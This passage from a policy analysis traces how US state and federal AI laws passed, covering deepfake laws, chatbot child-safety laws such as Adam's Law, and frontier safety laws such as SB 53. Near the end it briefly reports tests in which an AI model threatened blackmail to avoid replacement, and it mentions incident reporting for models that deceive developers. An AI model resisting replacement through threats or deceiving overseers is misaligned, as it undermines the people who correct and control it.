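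In other states, legislators succeeded only after earlier bills failed. A South Dakota bill failed a few weeks after the robocall, and another passed in 2025. Maryland's bills failed in 2024 and 2025 before one became law in 2026. Louisiana's governor vetoed two bills in June 2024, and the state enacted a different one two years later. This looks more like Kingdon's "softening up," in which policymakers slowly get used to a proposal, than a rush through a brief policy window. By 2026, legislators could also copy many other states' laws.

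Most of the laws also do not seem to be designed with the robocall in mind, since a person who fakes the president's voice to keep voters at home will not label the call as fake. The NCSL (2024) observed that parties and advertisers might follow the rules while malicious actors would not. Disclosure laws are better suited to campaigns that publish advertisements under their own names.

The robocall's clearest effect on the state laws was probably to speed them up, because it gave sponsors a recent and easily understood example in the spring of 2024. Some bills may have passed a year or two earlier than they otherwise would have. Sexual deepfakes had many more victims, and laws on them spread to more states. Ballotpedia's *State of Deepfake Legislation 2025 Mid-Year Report* (2025) found that 45 states had such a law by July 2025, up from 32 in January, while the number of states with laws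 on political deepfakes rose from 21 to 28.

### Whether deepfakes changed votes

There is little evidence that deepfakes affected the 2024 elections. Kuckuk (2025), an elections specialist at the NCSL, told Vermont legislators in April 2025 that campaigns were not yet using them much. Techdirt's *FCC Fines Lingo Telecom $1 Million Over Sloppy Biden AI Deepfake* doubted that the robocall had reached many people or had much effect. There were 9,581 calls placed, and fewer people than that must have listened to the message, since some would have hung up.

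Under the caller ID law, the FCC needed to prove only that Kramer intended to defraud voters or cause harm, not that any voter stayed home because of him. The lack of evidence also does not prove that the call had no effect. Private phone calls are hard to observe, and a voter who missed the primary because of a false message might never learn that it was false.

Legislators still acted mainly on a prediction. Public Citizen argues that a convincing fake released hours before the polls open could change the result before anyone could expose it. The robocall showed that someone could attempt this cheaply, but not that it would work. Election deepfake laws are therefore closer to a response to a catastrophe warning than sexual deepfake laws are, although the harm they anticipate is far smaller and the remedy much clearer. Many states have passed laws against this mostly predicted harm, so the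 lack of a victim cannot be the only reason rules for frontier AI have struggled.

It is also unclear how much disclosure labels, the chosen remedy, help. Kuckuk reported that research had not established whether they work, that their effects are small and that a label may hurt the campaign that uses it. An honest campaign that labels a harmless AI-generated image might then be worse off than a dishonest one that leaves the label off.

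### The 2026 midterms

By the 2026 midterm campaign, candidates were using deepfakes openly. MultiState noted in July that several advertisements had included AI-generated or altered material. Intelligibberish's *Deepfakes Flood the 2026 Midterms as Federal Regulators Sit Paralyzed* (2026), an unsigned web article, describes a video that Representative Mike Collins's campaign released in November 2025, when he was trying to unseat Georgia Senator Jon Ossoff. In the video, a fabricated Ossoff mocked farmers and defended a government shutdown. A small on-screen notice disclosed the use of AI.

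Disclosure laws were written for videos like this one. Their main weakness is that, in most states that regulate election deepfakes, a campaign can legally attribute invented words to its opponent if the video carries a notice legible enough to meet the legal standard.

Georgia had no such law. Both chambers of its legislature voted for a deepfake bill, SB 9, in March 2025, but it had not been enacted when the video appeared. The bill failed in January 2026, about two months after the video. If incidents drive legislation, a fake of the state's own senator should have revived a bill so close to passing.

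## Parents and survivors as organised advocates

An incident may hold the public's attention for a few weeks, but a bill can take most of a year to pass. Victims and parents have kept pressing lawmakers on sexual deepfakes and chatbots after that attention fades, usually with help from organisations that know how a legislature works.

Advocacy often starts with a lawsuit. After a child's death, the parents may have the chatbot conversations on the child's phone, which otherwise only the company holds. Their complaint puts the conversations and their interpretation of them on the public record, and journalists can report both without investigating the death themselves. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* counted at least 75 lawsuits in state and federal courts over alleged harms from chatbots, many of them involving children.

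An advocacy group then provides staff, a draft bill and introductions to possible sponsors. The parent testifies at hearings, where opponents have to make their case in front of the parent. The sponsor may name the bill after the child. Once both chambers have passed it, the family and the group urge the governor or president not to veto it. A campaign can skip some of these stages and can fail at any of them.

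### Elliston Berry, Francesca Mani and the Take It Down Act

The campaign for the federal Take It Down Act began without a lawsuit. In 2023 a classmate of Elliston Berry, a high school pupil in Aledo, Texas, used AI to make fake nude pictures of her and her friends. Francesca Mani learned that boys at her high school in Westfield, New Jersey, had done the same to her and other girls. Both girls and their mothers spoke publicly about what had happened and asked legislators to act.

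Berry's mother spent months trying to get Snapchat to delete the pictures, then took her complaint to Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas. Cruz introduced the bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Maria Elvira Salazar, a Florida Republican, and Madeleine Dean, a Pennsylvania Democrat, led the effort in the House.

The Act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, whether the image is real or AI-generated. It also requires platforms to remove the image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim and to make reasonable efforts to find copies. The removal duty closely matches the complaint Berry's family had brought to Cruz, since a criminal ban alone would have punished the classmate but left the pictures online.

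The Senate approved the bill late in 2024, but that Congress ended before the House had voted. Early in 2025 the Senate approved it again by unanimous consent. Melania Trump, the first lady, supported the bill and appeared with both girls at the Capitol, and the House then passed it with almost no dissent. President Trump signed it in May 2025.

The girls probably influenced the bill's content and gave its sponsors a reason to keep trying after it expired. However, their campaign can't show how much a victim's story achieves against powerful opponents, because Meta, Snap and other large platforms endorsed the bill. The main critics were civil-liberties groups, which feared that people would use false requests to remove lawful material.

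Some advocates for victims shared this concern. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which had campaigned for years for a federal crime of this kind, welcomed the criminal provisions but regretted that Congress had combined them with removal rules the group considered easy to misuse. Encode, a youth organisation that works on AI policy, supported both the Act and the DEFIANCE Act, a separate bill that would let victims sue people who make or distribute such images.

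The criminal provisions applied at once, but platforms had a year to prepare for the removal duty, which began in May 2026. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces that duty. If a platform ignores a victim's request, the victim can complain to the FTC but cannot sue the platform under the Act. The parents who campaigned for chatbot laws have fought hardest for that right.

### Megan Garcia and SB 243

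While SB 243 was before the legislature, Sewell Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, held a press conference with the bill's author, Senator Steve Padilla, to call for its passage. *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*, from Padilla's office, reports that she also testified at several hearings. Adam Raine died in April 2025, after Padilla had filed the bill.

The Raine case became important in the final weeks. In August, after learning of it, Padilla wrote to every member of the legislature about the need for safeguards. Rowe (2025), in *Landmark California Bill Is First in Nation to Regulate AI Chatbots*, writes that the bill also gained attention from news reports on internal Meta documents that described its chatbot having "romantic" conversations with children. In September the FTC announced an investigation of seven companies' chatbots. These three stories came within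 a few weeks, so nobody can isolate the effect of the Raine lawsuit on the September votes.

Garcia said after the signing that companion chatbots would no longer be able to speak to a child about suicide, but the law does not guarantee this, because a chatbot could still fail even if the company follows its crisis protocol. From July 2027 companies must also report every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will publish the data. Those reports could eventually show how often users express suicidal thoughts to chatbots, which no lawsuit can establish.

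Garcia also praised leaders who were "not influenced by big tech", although several child-safety groups had by then withdrawn their support. A parent may reasonably prefer a weak law now to a strong one later, while an organisation that will return to the legislature every year may worry more that other states will copy the weak law. NPR reports that chatbot bills in several states largely followed SB 243.

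Later that September, Garcia and Matthew Raine, Adam's father, testified at a Senate hearing in Washington. Raine told the senators that his son first used ChatGPT for homework help and within a few months was treating it as his closest companion, according to CBN's *After Teen's Death, California Passes 'Adam's Law' to Regulate AI Chatbots*. Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican who chaired the hearing, later sponsored the GUARD Act. The hearing gave the parents a national audience but has not yet led to a federal law.

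### The Raines and the governor

Matthew and Maria Raine campaigned for AB 1064, the stricter bill that Newsom vetoed in October 2025. In a letter to him, they described the ordinary things they should have been doing with their son that autumn, such as helping him get a driving licence. Another 153 parents who had lost children to what they considered harm from social media or AI urged Newsom to sign AB 1064 and a second bill, according to Common Sense Media's *Families Devastated by Tragedy Urge Governor Newsom to Sign Kids’ Online Safety*. Parents RISE!, a new movement led by bereaved parents, had organised them.

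Newsom vetoed AB 1064 anyway, but in his veto message he promised to work with legislators on a better bill the next year, a commitment the families could hold him to.

Common Sense Media had sponsored AB 1064, which in California usually means that an outside organisation proposes a bill, helps to draft it and organises support. After the veto, the group turned to the ballot, since Californians can pass laws by popular vote without the governor's signature. OpenAI had its own measure, and in January 2026 the two partnered on the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Jim Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, said in its announcement that they did not want to "confuse voters with competing measures". KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot* reported that he was interested in any strategy that would get child-safety rules passed.

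Many of his allies objected. The Raines were suing OpenAI, and now the group that had championed their preferred bill was writing the rules with the company. In February, Common Cause (2026) and other groups warned committee chairs in a letter that the measure would exempt AI companies from existing California law. In March, a coalition that included EPIC (2026) asked OpenAI to withdraw the measure, arguing that it protected children too narrowly, limited families' ability to sue and set a precedent for companies to write the rules that govern them.

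By the time Common Sense Media and OpenAI abandoned their measure, legislators had taken up the subject. The legislators' bill built on the measure's framework, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026). Common Sense Media therefore still supplied much of the bill's structure, which it had developed with help from OpenAI, the company the Raines were suing.

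### How Adam's Law changed before the signature

Senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 1119 on 17 February 2026. He wrote it with Assemblymembers Buffy Wicks and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1064. The Senate approved it by 39 votes to none in May, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1119*. The Assembly passed the final version by 64 to 4 on 31 August, according to *A Victory for Children*, from Padilla's office. Lawmakers named it Adam's Law.

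The bill Newsom signed on 10 September differs in several ways from the version in the committee's July analysis. The right-hand column follows National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* and Eichen and Leong's *Adam's Law* (2026).

| Subject | Bill in July | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Telling parents | Notify a linked parent within 12 hours of signs of a substantial risk of harm | After a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, notify a linked parent or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line |
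| Risk assessment | Every year | Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot |
| Independent audits | Every year | First due by January 2029, or before a later first release, then every two years |
| Families' lawsuits | Actual and punitive damages for any violation that caused actual harm | Actual damages for harm from violations of certain duties |
| Simulated romance | No specific provision | Reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from expressing or simulating romantic interest in a child |

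The first four changes favoured the companies, but the last added a protection for children. The signed law requires companies to take reasonable measures against chatbots that encourage children to rely on them for emotional support or that flatter children excessively. A teachers' union had wanted a clear ban on chatbots that simulate affection or friendship with children, and two child-advocacy groups had wanted to borrow from a New York bill based on AB 1064.

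The law keeps strict default settings that only a parent can change. Under these settings, a child may use a companion chatbot for up to an hour at a time and two hours a day, and the chatbot may not send push notifications or remember past conversations. Somewhat different rules on memory apply from the age of 16. TechNet had objected that these limits would also apply to a 17-year-old using a general assistant for schoolwork. CBN reports that the Raines welcomed the memory provision. The provision addresses their account of Adam's relationship with ChatGPT more directly than the reminders in SB 243 did.

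The liability clause allows a child, or a parent acting for the child, to sue over violations of the duties on crisis response, protective design, default settings, parental controls, notices and harmful conduct. Financial harm must exceed $1,000, and emotional harm must be serious. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A family no longer needs to persuade a court that a chatbot maker owes children a duty, but it may still find it hard to win, because the company has to take only "reasonable" measures against harmful conduct and the family must show that a violation caused the harm.

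Most of the duties begin on 1 July 2027. The law replaces SB 243's rules for known minors but not its crisis protocol, which covers users of all ages.

### OpenAI's negotiation and Anthropic's exemption

OpenAI (2026) announced its support in a letter to Newsom dated 28 August, the day the Assembly last amended the bill. Forlini (2026) reports in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* that Ann O'Leary, an OpenAI vice president, had worked with the bill's three authors and that the talks were sometimes tense. A year earlier, OpenAI had argued that state AI laws would burden companies with inconsistent rules.

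OpenAI had its own reasons to accept the law. After the Raines sued, it announced controls that would let parents link their accounts to a teenager's, switch off memory and receive an alert if the system detected acute distress. A law that requires similar controls costs OpenAI less than it costs a competitor that has to build them. That advantage does not explain why OpenAI accepted audits, time limits and lawsuits, which went well beyond its existing product. The company may have expected some law to pass and wanted to influence the terms.

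An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon had been "equally involved". According to Forlini, Anthropic negotiated its way out of the bill because it does not allow users under 18. But Eichen and Leong describe a general rule under which any operator that identifies and excludes minors only has to check ages and publish a description of how it does so.

Anthropic still has to check ages. For a chatbot app, the operator can rely on an age signal from the phone's operating system or app store. A website may have no such signal, and California's proposed regulations treat a user's own statement of age as insufficient. They allow facial analysis, government identification and cryptographic methods that confirm a person's age group without revealing anything else. A company that excludes minors only through its terms of service would therefore have to do more.

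The rule also lets any company avoid the costlier duties by shutting minors out. Newsom had vetoed AB 1064 partly because he feared that companies would do that. Adam's Law leaves the choice to companies, and many may shut minors out if audits and lawsuits prove expensive enough.

### Cynthia Montoya in Colorado

Cynthia Montoya's daughter Juliana was 13 when she died by suicide in November 2023. After police analysed Juliana's phone, Montoya concluded that Character.AI chatbots had introduced her daughter to sexual conversations she had not asked for, and that the resulting shame had contributed to her death. Montoya sued the company, which settled with her and other families in January 2026.

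She also asked Colorado legislators for a law. According to NPR, Sean Camacho, a Democratic representative, told her she could comment on a draft, but then his office went silent for weeks. House Bill 26-1263 was introduced in February without her input. Its sponsors had worked with Healthier Colorado, a nonprofit, which worked with Google, according to an anonymous person with knowledge of the matter. A Republican legislator, also anonymous, said a Google lobbyist had been looking for sponsors for the bill.

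Montoya objected that the bill imposed no duty of care, a general duty to develop the product responsibly. The bill also exempted twelve kinds of chatbot, including those inside search engines. Companies that know a user is a minor must take "technically feasible" measures against sexual content. Laura Marquez-Garrett, a lawyer who represented Montoya, argued that companies would decide for themselves what was feasible. On her reading, a company could escape liability for sexual abuse by showing that it could not make its product safe, a defence that existing law does not offer. Camacho replied that the bill targeted chatbots that groom children or talk them into self-harm, and that it needed exemptions for ordinary commercial uses.

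The exemptions are open to dispute. Marjorie Connolly of the Tech Oversight Project told NPR that ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude could claim to be tools designed mainly for developers or researchers. That argument would be hard to make for ChatGPT, which OpenAI promotes to the general public. Google's Gemini might have a better claim under the exemption for search engines. But Eichen and Leong read Colorado's law as requiring age estimation for any publicly available conversational AI service. The courts or the attorney general may have to settle which services the exemptions cover.

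Montoya's case, like those of Garcia and the Raines, involved a death, a lawsuit and national press coverage, but she had no organisation with its own draft bill and a committed sponsor in the legislature. Her case suggests that a family's story can help pass a chatbot bill without giving the family any control over the bill's contents.

### The groups behind the families

The organisations that work with families fall into several types, with different interests.

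- National campaign groups provide lobbyists and bill text. Common Sense Media, which reviews films, games and apps for parents, raises money from donors and from companies that distribute its reviews. The Transparency Coalition and the Tech Oversight Project also campaign on AI bills.
- Parents' organisations bring people to hearings and collect signatures. They include Mothers Against Media Addiction, ParentsTogether Action and Parents RISE!.
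- Youth organisations speak for the generation that uses the products. Encode, the best known of them on AI, described itself as a movement of 1,300 young people.
- Lawyers such as those at the Social Media Victims Law Center bring the cases. Firms of this kind usually take a share of what their clients win, so they have a financial as well as a principled reason to oppose bills that limit lawsuits.

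These groups often disagree about how much to accept. In April 2026 Encode supported SB 1119 while the Children's Advocacy Institute, at the University of San Diego's law school, opposed it, according to the California Senate's *SB 1119*. By July the institute was offering to support the bill if legislators made it stricter. Such disagreement can help a sponsor present the bill as a compromise between companies that find it too harsh and parents who find it too mild. It can also lead a governor to conclude that a veto will not unite the advocates against him.

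Some of the same groups have supported rules for frontier AI. Common Sense Media, Mothers Against Media Addiction and Suicide Awareness Voices of Education signed the coalition letter for SB 53 that Encode AI (2025) published. The signatories used a child-safety argument to support a law on catastrophic risk, arguing that early action could avoid a repeat of the harm that unregulated social media had done to children.

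### Why children attract votes from both parties

The political scientists Anne Schneider and Helen Ingram argued in a 1993 article that lawmakers treat a group according to whether the public regards it as deserving and whether it has political power. Deserving and powerful groups, such as veterans, get generous benefits and few burdens. Groups with power but a poor reputation, which the theory calls contenders, get benefits that the public seldom notices and burdens that look tougher than they are. Those with neither power nor a good reputation, such as criminals, get punished.

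Children are the standard example of the remaining type, which Schneider and Ingram called dependents. The public thinks they deserve help, but they can't vote or make donations. Politicians gain from being seen to protect them and lose little by giving them less than they need. The theory therefore predicts that children's bills will pass unanimously but contain only modest measures.

Nobody voted against SB 1119 in the Senate, and at the signing ceremony Democratic and Republican politicians spoke about their own experiences as parents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). A Republican who distrusts regulation can support a bill that gives parents control, and a Democrat who distrusts large companies can support the same bill for its audits and penalties, without either having to accept the other's view of AI.

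SB 243 also fits the prediction about a law's contents. The AI companies resemble contenders, and the law publicly imposed a burden on them that their lobbyists had lightened. Adam's Law fits less well because it includes duties, such as outside audits, that companies had previously managed to remove.

Parents may explain the difference, because children have little political power but their parents vote, testify and sue. Once parents organise, children look less like the powerless group in the theory, and legislators have more reason to give them benefits that impose real costs on companies. Schneider and Ingram also thought that policies change how people see themselves politically. SB 243 gave families a right to sue and a record of success, which may have made it easier for them to demand more a year later.

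Framing the issue as child safety leaves out adults. In March 2026 the family of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, sued Google over his death, alleging that he had developed a relationship with its Gemini chatbot and that it had encouraged him to commit violence. Google said that AI models were "not perfect" and that Gemini had referred him to a crisis hotline. Adam's Law would not have required any protection for him as an identified adult. The committee itself lists a 23-year-old from Texas among its cases and cites an estimate, based on OpenAI's data, that roughly 560,000 weekly ChatGPT users may show signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania.

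The privacy group Oakland Privacy asked legislators to extend the bill to all users. Legislators did not, perhaps because adults can claim a right to choose their own companions and many voters hold them responsible for the choice. Adults who want to use a chatbot will still bear some of the burden of protecting children, because an operator must either determine their age or apply the child settings to them too.

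### Whether legislators treat allegations as findings

A legal complaint is one side's account, written by lawyers to win a case. Critics of incident-driven laws object that legislators and campaigners repeat these accounts as though a court had confirmed them.

There is some evidence for this objection. Padilla's office wrote that Adam Raine died "after coaching by ChatGPT", without noting that this was an allegation, although its announcement of SB 243 a year earlier had used the word "allegedly". The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119* analysis referred to incidents "resulting in users harming themselves". The Assembly committee's staff introduced their list as cases in which people had alleged that a chatbot contributed to harm, but then described the chatbot's conduct in several of them as fact. For two of those cases, the staff relied on a press release from the lawyers who had brought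 the suits.

Character.AI settled the Setzer and Montoya cases before a trial that might have made more of its internal records public, so there was no verdict on whether its chatbots contributed to the deaths. The Raines' case against OpenAI continues, and the company denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death.

A list of deaths after chatbot use cannot show whether there were more deaths than there would have been without chatbots. The Assembly committee cites a report by Minnesota's attorney general that roughly half of teenagers use companion chatbots, so many teenagers who die by suicide will have used one even if chatbots have no effect on the risk. The complaints also describe what the chatbots wrote, but a reply can be dangerous without having caused a death.

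Defenders of the laws can answer that legislators do not need the same proof as a court, because they are deciding what precautions everyone should take in future, not whether a company must pay for one death. Some of the evidence is independent of the lawsuits. The committee cites a 2026 study by Stanford researchers, who found that AI systems endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49 percent more often than human respondents. That finding supports a rule against excessive flattery, though it is not evidence about suicide.

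In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to the leading companies about parents' reports that chatbots had groomed children, encouraged eating disorders or told children to hide things from their families. The attorneys general asked for independent audits and child-safety assessments, and SB 1119 includes both. These reports are also unproven, but there are more of them, and not all of the parents who made them had gone to court.

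The objection is stronger against some provisions than others. Referring a suicidal user to a crisis service imposes little burden and would be sensible even if no chatbot had contributed to a death. Age checks affect every user's privacy, and a two-hour limit also applies to teenagers who come to no harm, so the case for those provisions depends much more on how often chatbots harm children.

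## Frontier safety laws passed without an identified victim

Between September 2025 and July 2026, California, New York and Illinois enacted laws meant to prevent catastrophes caused by frontier AI. Nobody could testify as a victim, because no such catastrophe had happened. These laws are the best evidence against the view that legislators act only after someone is hurt. They are milder than the first bill of this kind, which California's governor vetoed in 2024.

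### SB 1047 and the veto

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote that first bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). It would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million, along with expensive modified versions of them. Before training, a developer would have had to secure the model against theft, be able to shut it down and write a safety protocol. Before release, it would have had to test whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. The bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. It would also have required companies that rent out large computing clusters to find out whether their customers meant to train a covered model.

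Supporters of California's SB 1047 relied on catastrophe warnings. In June 2024 the staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) opened their analysis with a letter in which current and former employees of AI companies listed human extinction among the risks. Staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee quoted the 2023 open letter that called for a pause in AI development. The bill's sponsors included an affiliate of the Center for AI Safety, the group that had published the statement on extinction risk from AI. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also backed the bill.

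The warnings were enough to get the bill through the legislature. The Senate approved an early version 32 to 1, and both chambers passed the final text in August 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) did not require an identified victim before regulating. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not "afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and rejected the claim that there was no problem to solve. He wanted rules based on empirical evidence, and he contrasted SB 1047 with more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" that he had signed in the previous 30 days. This partly supports the incident view, because he accepted laws on known risks and refused one on a predicted catastrophe. But large developers also had more reason to fight SB 1047 than any other bill, so the veto fits the opposition view just as well.

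Specifically, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might prove as dangerous, and that it applied the same strict standards whether or not anyone used a model in a risky setting.

### What took the place of an incident

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he had enlisted experts to help the state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley led the resulting working group. Its final report, released in June 2025, recommended transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent evaluation.

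The report helped Wiener's next bill, SB 53, in some of the ways an incident might have. It gave legislators a reason to return to the subject that year, and Newsom would have found it hard to dismiss advice from experts he had chosen. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) cites the report in its opening findings as a source of "sound principles".

The report's authority probably mattered more than its details. It warned against using a developer's size to decide whom to regulate, since small companies such as China's DeepSeek can build powerful models. SB 53 nonetheless imposes its main duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Legislators also removed the bill's audit requirement, although the working group had emphasised independent evaluation.

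Persistence also mattered. Wiener is a policy entrepreneur in Kingdon's sense, because he kept a proposal alive through a defeat and brought back a version that the governor could accept. SB 1047 had three sponsoring groups, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, and the last two also sponsored SB 53. In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), issued on the day of the veto, all three promised to keep working on AI safety legislation. Even the California Chamber of Commerce, which welcomed the veto, called efforts to promote AI safety "critical" and expected work on new standards the next year (CalChamber 2024).

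The largest developers had meanwhile begun to publish safety policies. Legislators could therefore require what companies already did, which added little burden and showed that the proposal was workable. In a letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic wrote that the bill would formalise practices that it and other developers already followed. It argued that without a law, competition could tempt developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. Anthropic, like OpenAI with Adam's Law, also stood to gain if its rivals had to match what it already did.

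Public opinion is a weaker explanation for these laws. In *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024), Economic Security California Action claimed that voters firmly supported SB 1047. The group sponsored the bill, so it was not neutral. If voters did support the bill, that did not prevent the 2024 veto, so popularity alone cannot explain why a frontier safety law was signed in 2025.

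### SB 1047 and SB 53 compared

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed | SB 53, signed |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with heavier duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million |
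| Liability | Damages, including punitive damages, and fines of up to 10 percent of the model's computing cost, or 30 percent for repeat violations | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to stop training and every copy it controls | No requirement |
| Release | Banned if the model poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Allowed, with a published summary of the risk assessment |
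| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | No requirement |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Public body | New Board of Frontier Models | Existing Office of Emergency Services |

SB 1047's liability standard would have required developers to take "reasonable care", and a court could have found a developer's precautions inadequate, partly by comparing them with those of similar companies. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but the law does not set a standard for how safe a model must be. A vague framework is hard to violate, and a company can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

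SB 1047's maximum fine for a first violation would have exceeded $10 million, because every model it covered cost more than $100 million to train. SB 53's maximum is $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of the smallest company that can incur it. SB 53 is stricter in one respect, because the attorney general can seek a fine when a company fails to publish a document, while SB 1047's fines based on training cost would have applied only if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

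The shutdown clause alarmed developers of open-source models, which anyone can download, because they feared having to build in a kill switch. The committee's staff replied in 2024 that the duty covered only copies under the developer's own control. SB 53 avoided this argument by leaving the clause out.

SB 53 still required audits, starting in 2030, until amendments on 5 September 2025 removed the requirement, less than a month before Newsom signed the bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed the removal among several changes made to address opponents' concerns. The amendments also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, so the new law does not protect outside specialists whom a company hires to test its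 models.

Without audits, the state has few ways to find out whether a company is following its framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that opposed adopting SB 53 as the national standard, argued in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's own suspicions.

SB 53 also narrows what counts as an incident. Under SB 1047, a developer would have had to report the theft or escape of a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, if this clearly raised the risk of critical harm. Under SB 53, the same event is reportable only if it results in death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm. Developers must still report a model that deceives them in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, even if no one is injured, unless this happens in a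 test designed to provoke deception. California will therefore receive fewer reports of near misses than it would have under SB 1047, and those reports could have supplied the evidence Newsom asked for.

Newsom's objection about smaller models applies to SB 53 as well, because its main duties cover only companies with over $500 million in revenue. He signed it anyway, which suggests that the weight of the duties mattered more in his veto of SB 1047 than that bill's focus on the largest developers. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet raised the objection again, asking legislators to focus on a model's risk and not its developer's size. They also asked for 60 days to correct violations before any penalty.

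### New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was similarly scaled back, but after the governor had signed it. Its sponsors, State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, cited serious risks from advanced models (Palfreyman, 2026, *New York’s RAISE Act’s Implications for AI Companies*). The legislature passed it in June 2025, before California passed SB 53. It applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million, required incident reports within 72 hours, and allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

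Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that legislators rewrite it through a "chapter amendment", which in New York is a follow-up bill agreed before the governor signs the original. In a memorandum, she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, replacing much of the text with California's. They adopted the $500 million revenue threshold and cut the fines to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

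New York kept some powers that California lacks. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write regulations under the law, so the state may be able to add detail to the duties without another vote of the legislature. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) also notes that New York went further than California on incident response and on disclosing company ownership. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

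### Illinois

Illinois reversed one of these concessions in SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Like the other two laws, it sets thresholds of 10^26 operations for all frontier developers and $500 million in revenue for the heavier duties. It requires developers to publish their safety practices, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers.

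The Illinois law requires an annual audit by an independent third party. Neither California nor New York has a comparable requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Most of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits begin a year later.

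The House approved the bill unanimously on 27 May (Varona, 2026, *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate*), five days after the Senate passed it, 52 to 5 according to anintent. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, while trade groups criticised its liability and audit provisions and its possible effects on open-source work.

Supporters in Illinois could point to existing laws in two other states and to inaction in Congress. Pritzker said at the signing that Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation, according to WTTW's *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026). Lawmakers estimated that the three states make up about 40 percent of the American AI market, so together they could set a national standard, Dougherty (2026) reported. Once a few states have acted, legislators elsewhere can copy them without waiting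 for an incident, much as they did with election deepfake laws.

### How supporters argued without a victim

Wiener's best-known argument for SB 1047 drew on regret about earlier technologies. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* quotes him telling TechCrunch, "We have a history with technology of waiting for harms to happen." He did not name an injured person, but anyone who had followed the debate over children and social media could think of examples.

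By 2025 he had changed his emphasis. In his statement to the Assembly committee on SB 53, he listed what the bill required and said that California could show "that safety does not stifle success". He cited no victim, used no analogy and did not mention extinction.

The committee's staff gave more vivid examples, some of them from laboratories. They described an exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which students without specialised training used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour, and tests in which an AI model threatened to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. Like a harm story, each example had a setting, a sequence of events and a bad outcome that a legislator could picture. But nobody was hurt in them, and the staff acknowledged that experts disagree considerably about how far they indicate a real danger.

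Staff also cited harms from other fields. The working group made the strongest comparison, to tobacco companies that concealed what they knew about smoking and lung cancer. The comparison suits SB 53 well because its lesson is that companies should disclose their research on risk. That lesson applies even if AI is less deadly than cigarettes, as long as developers know more about the risks than the public does.

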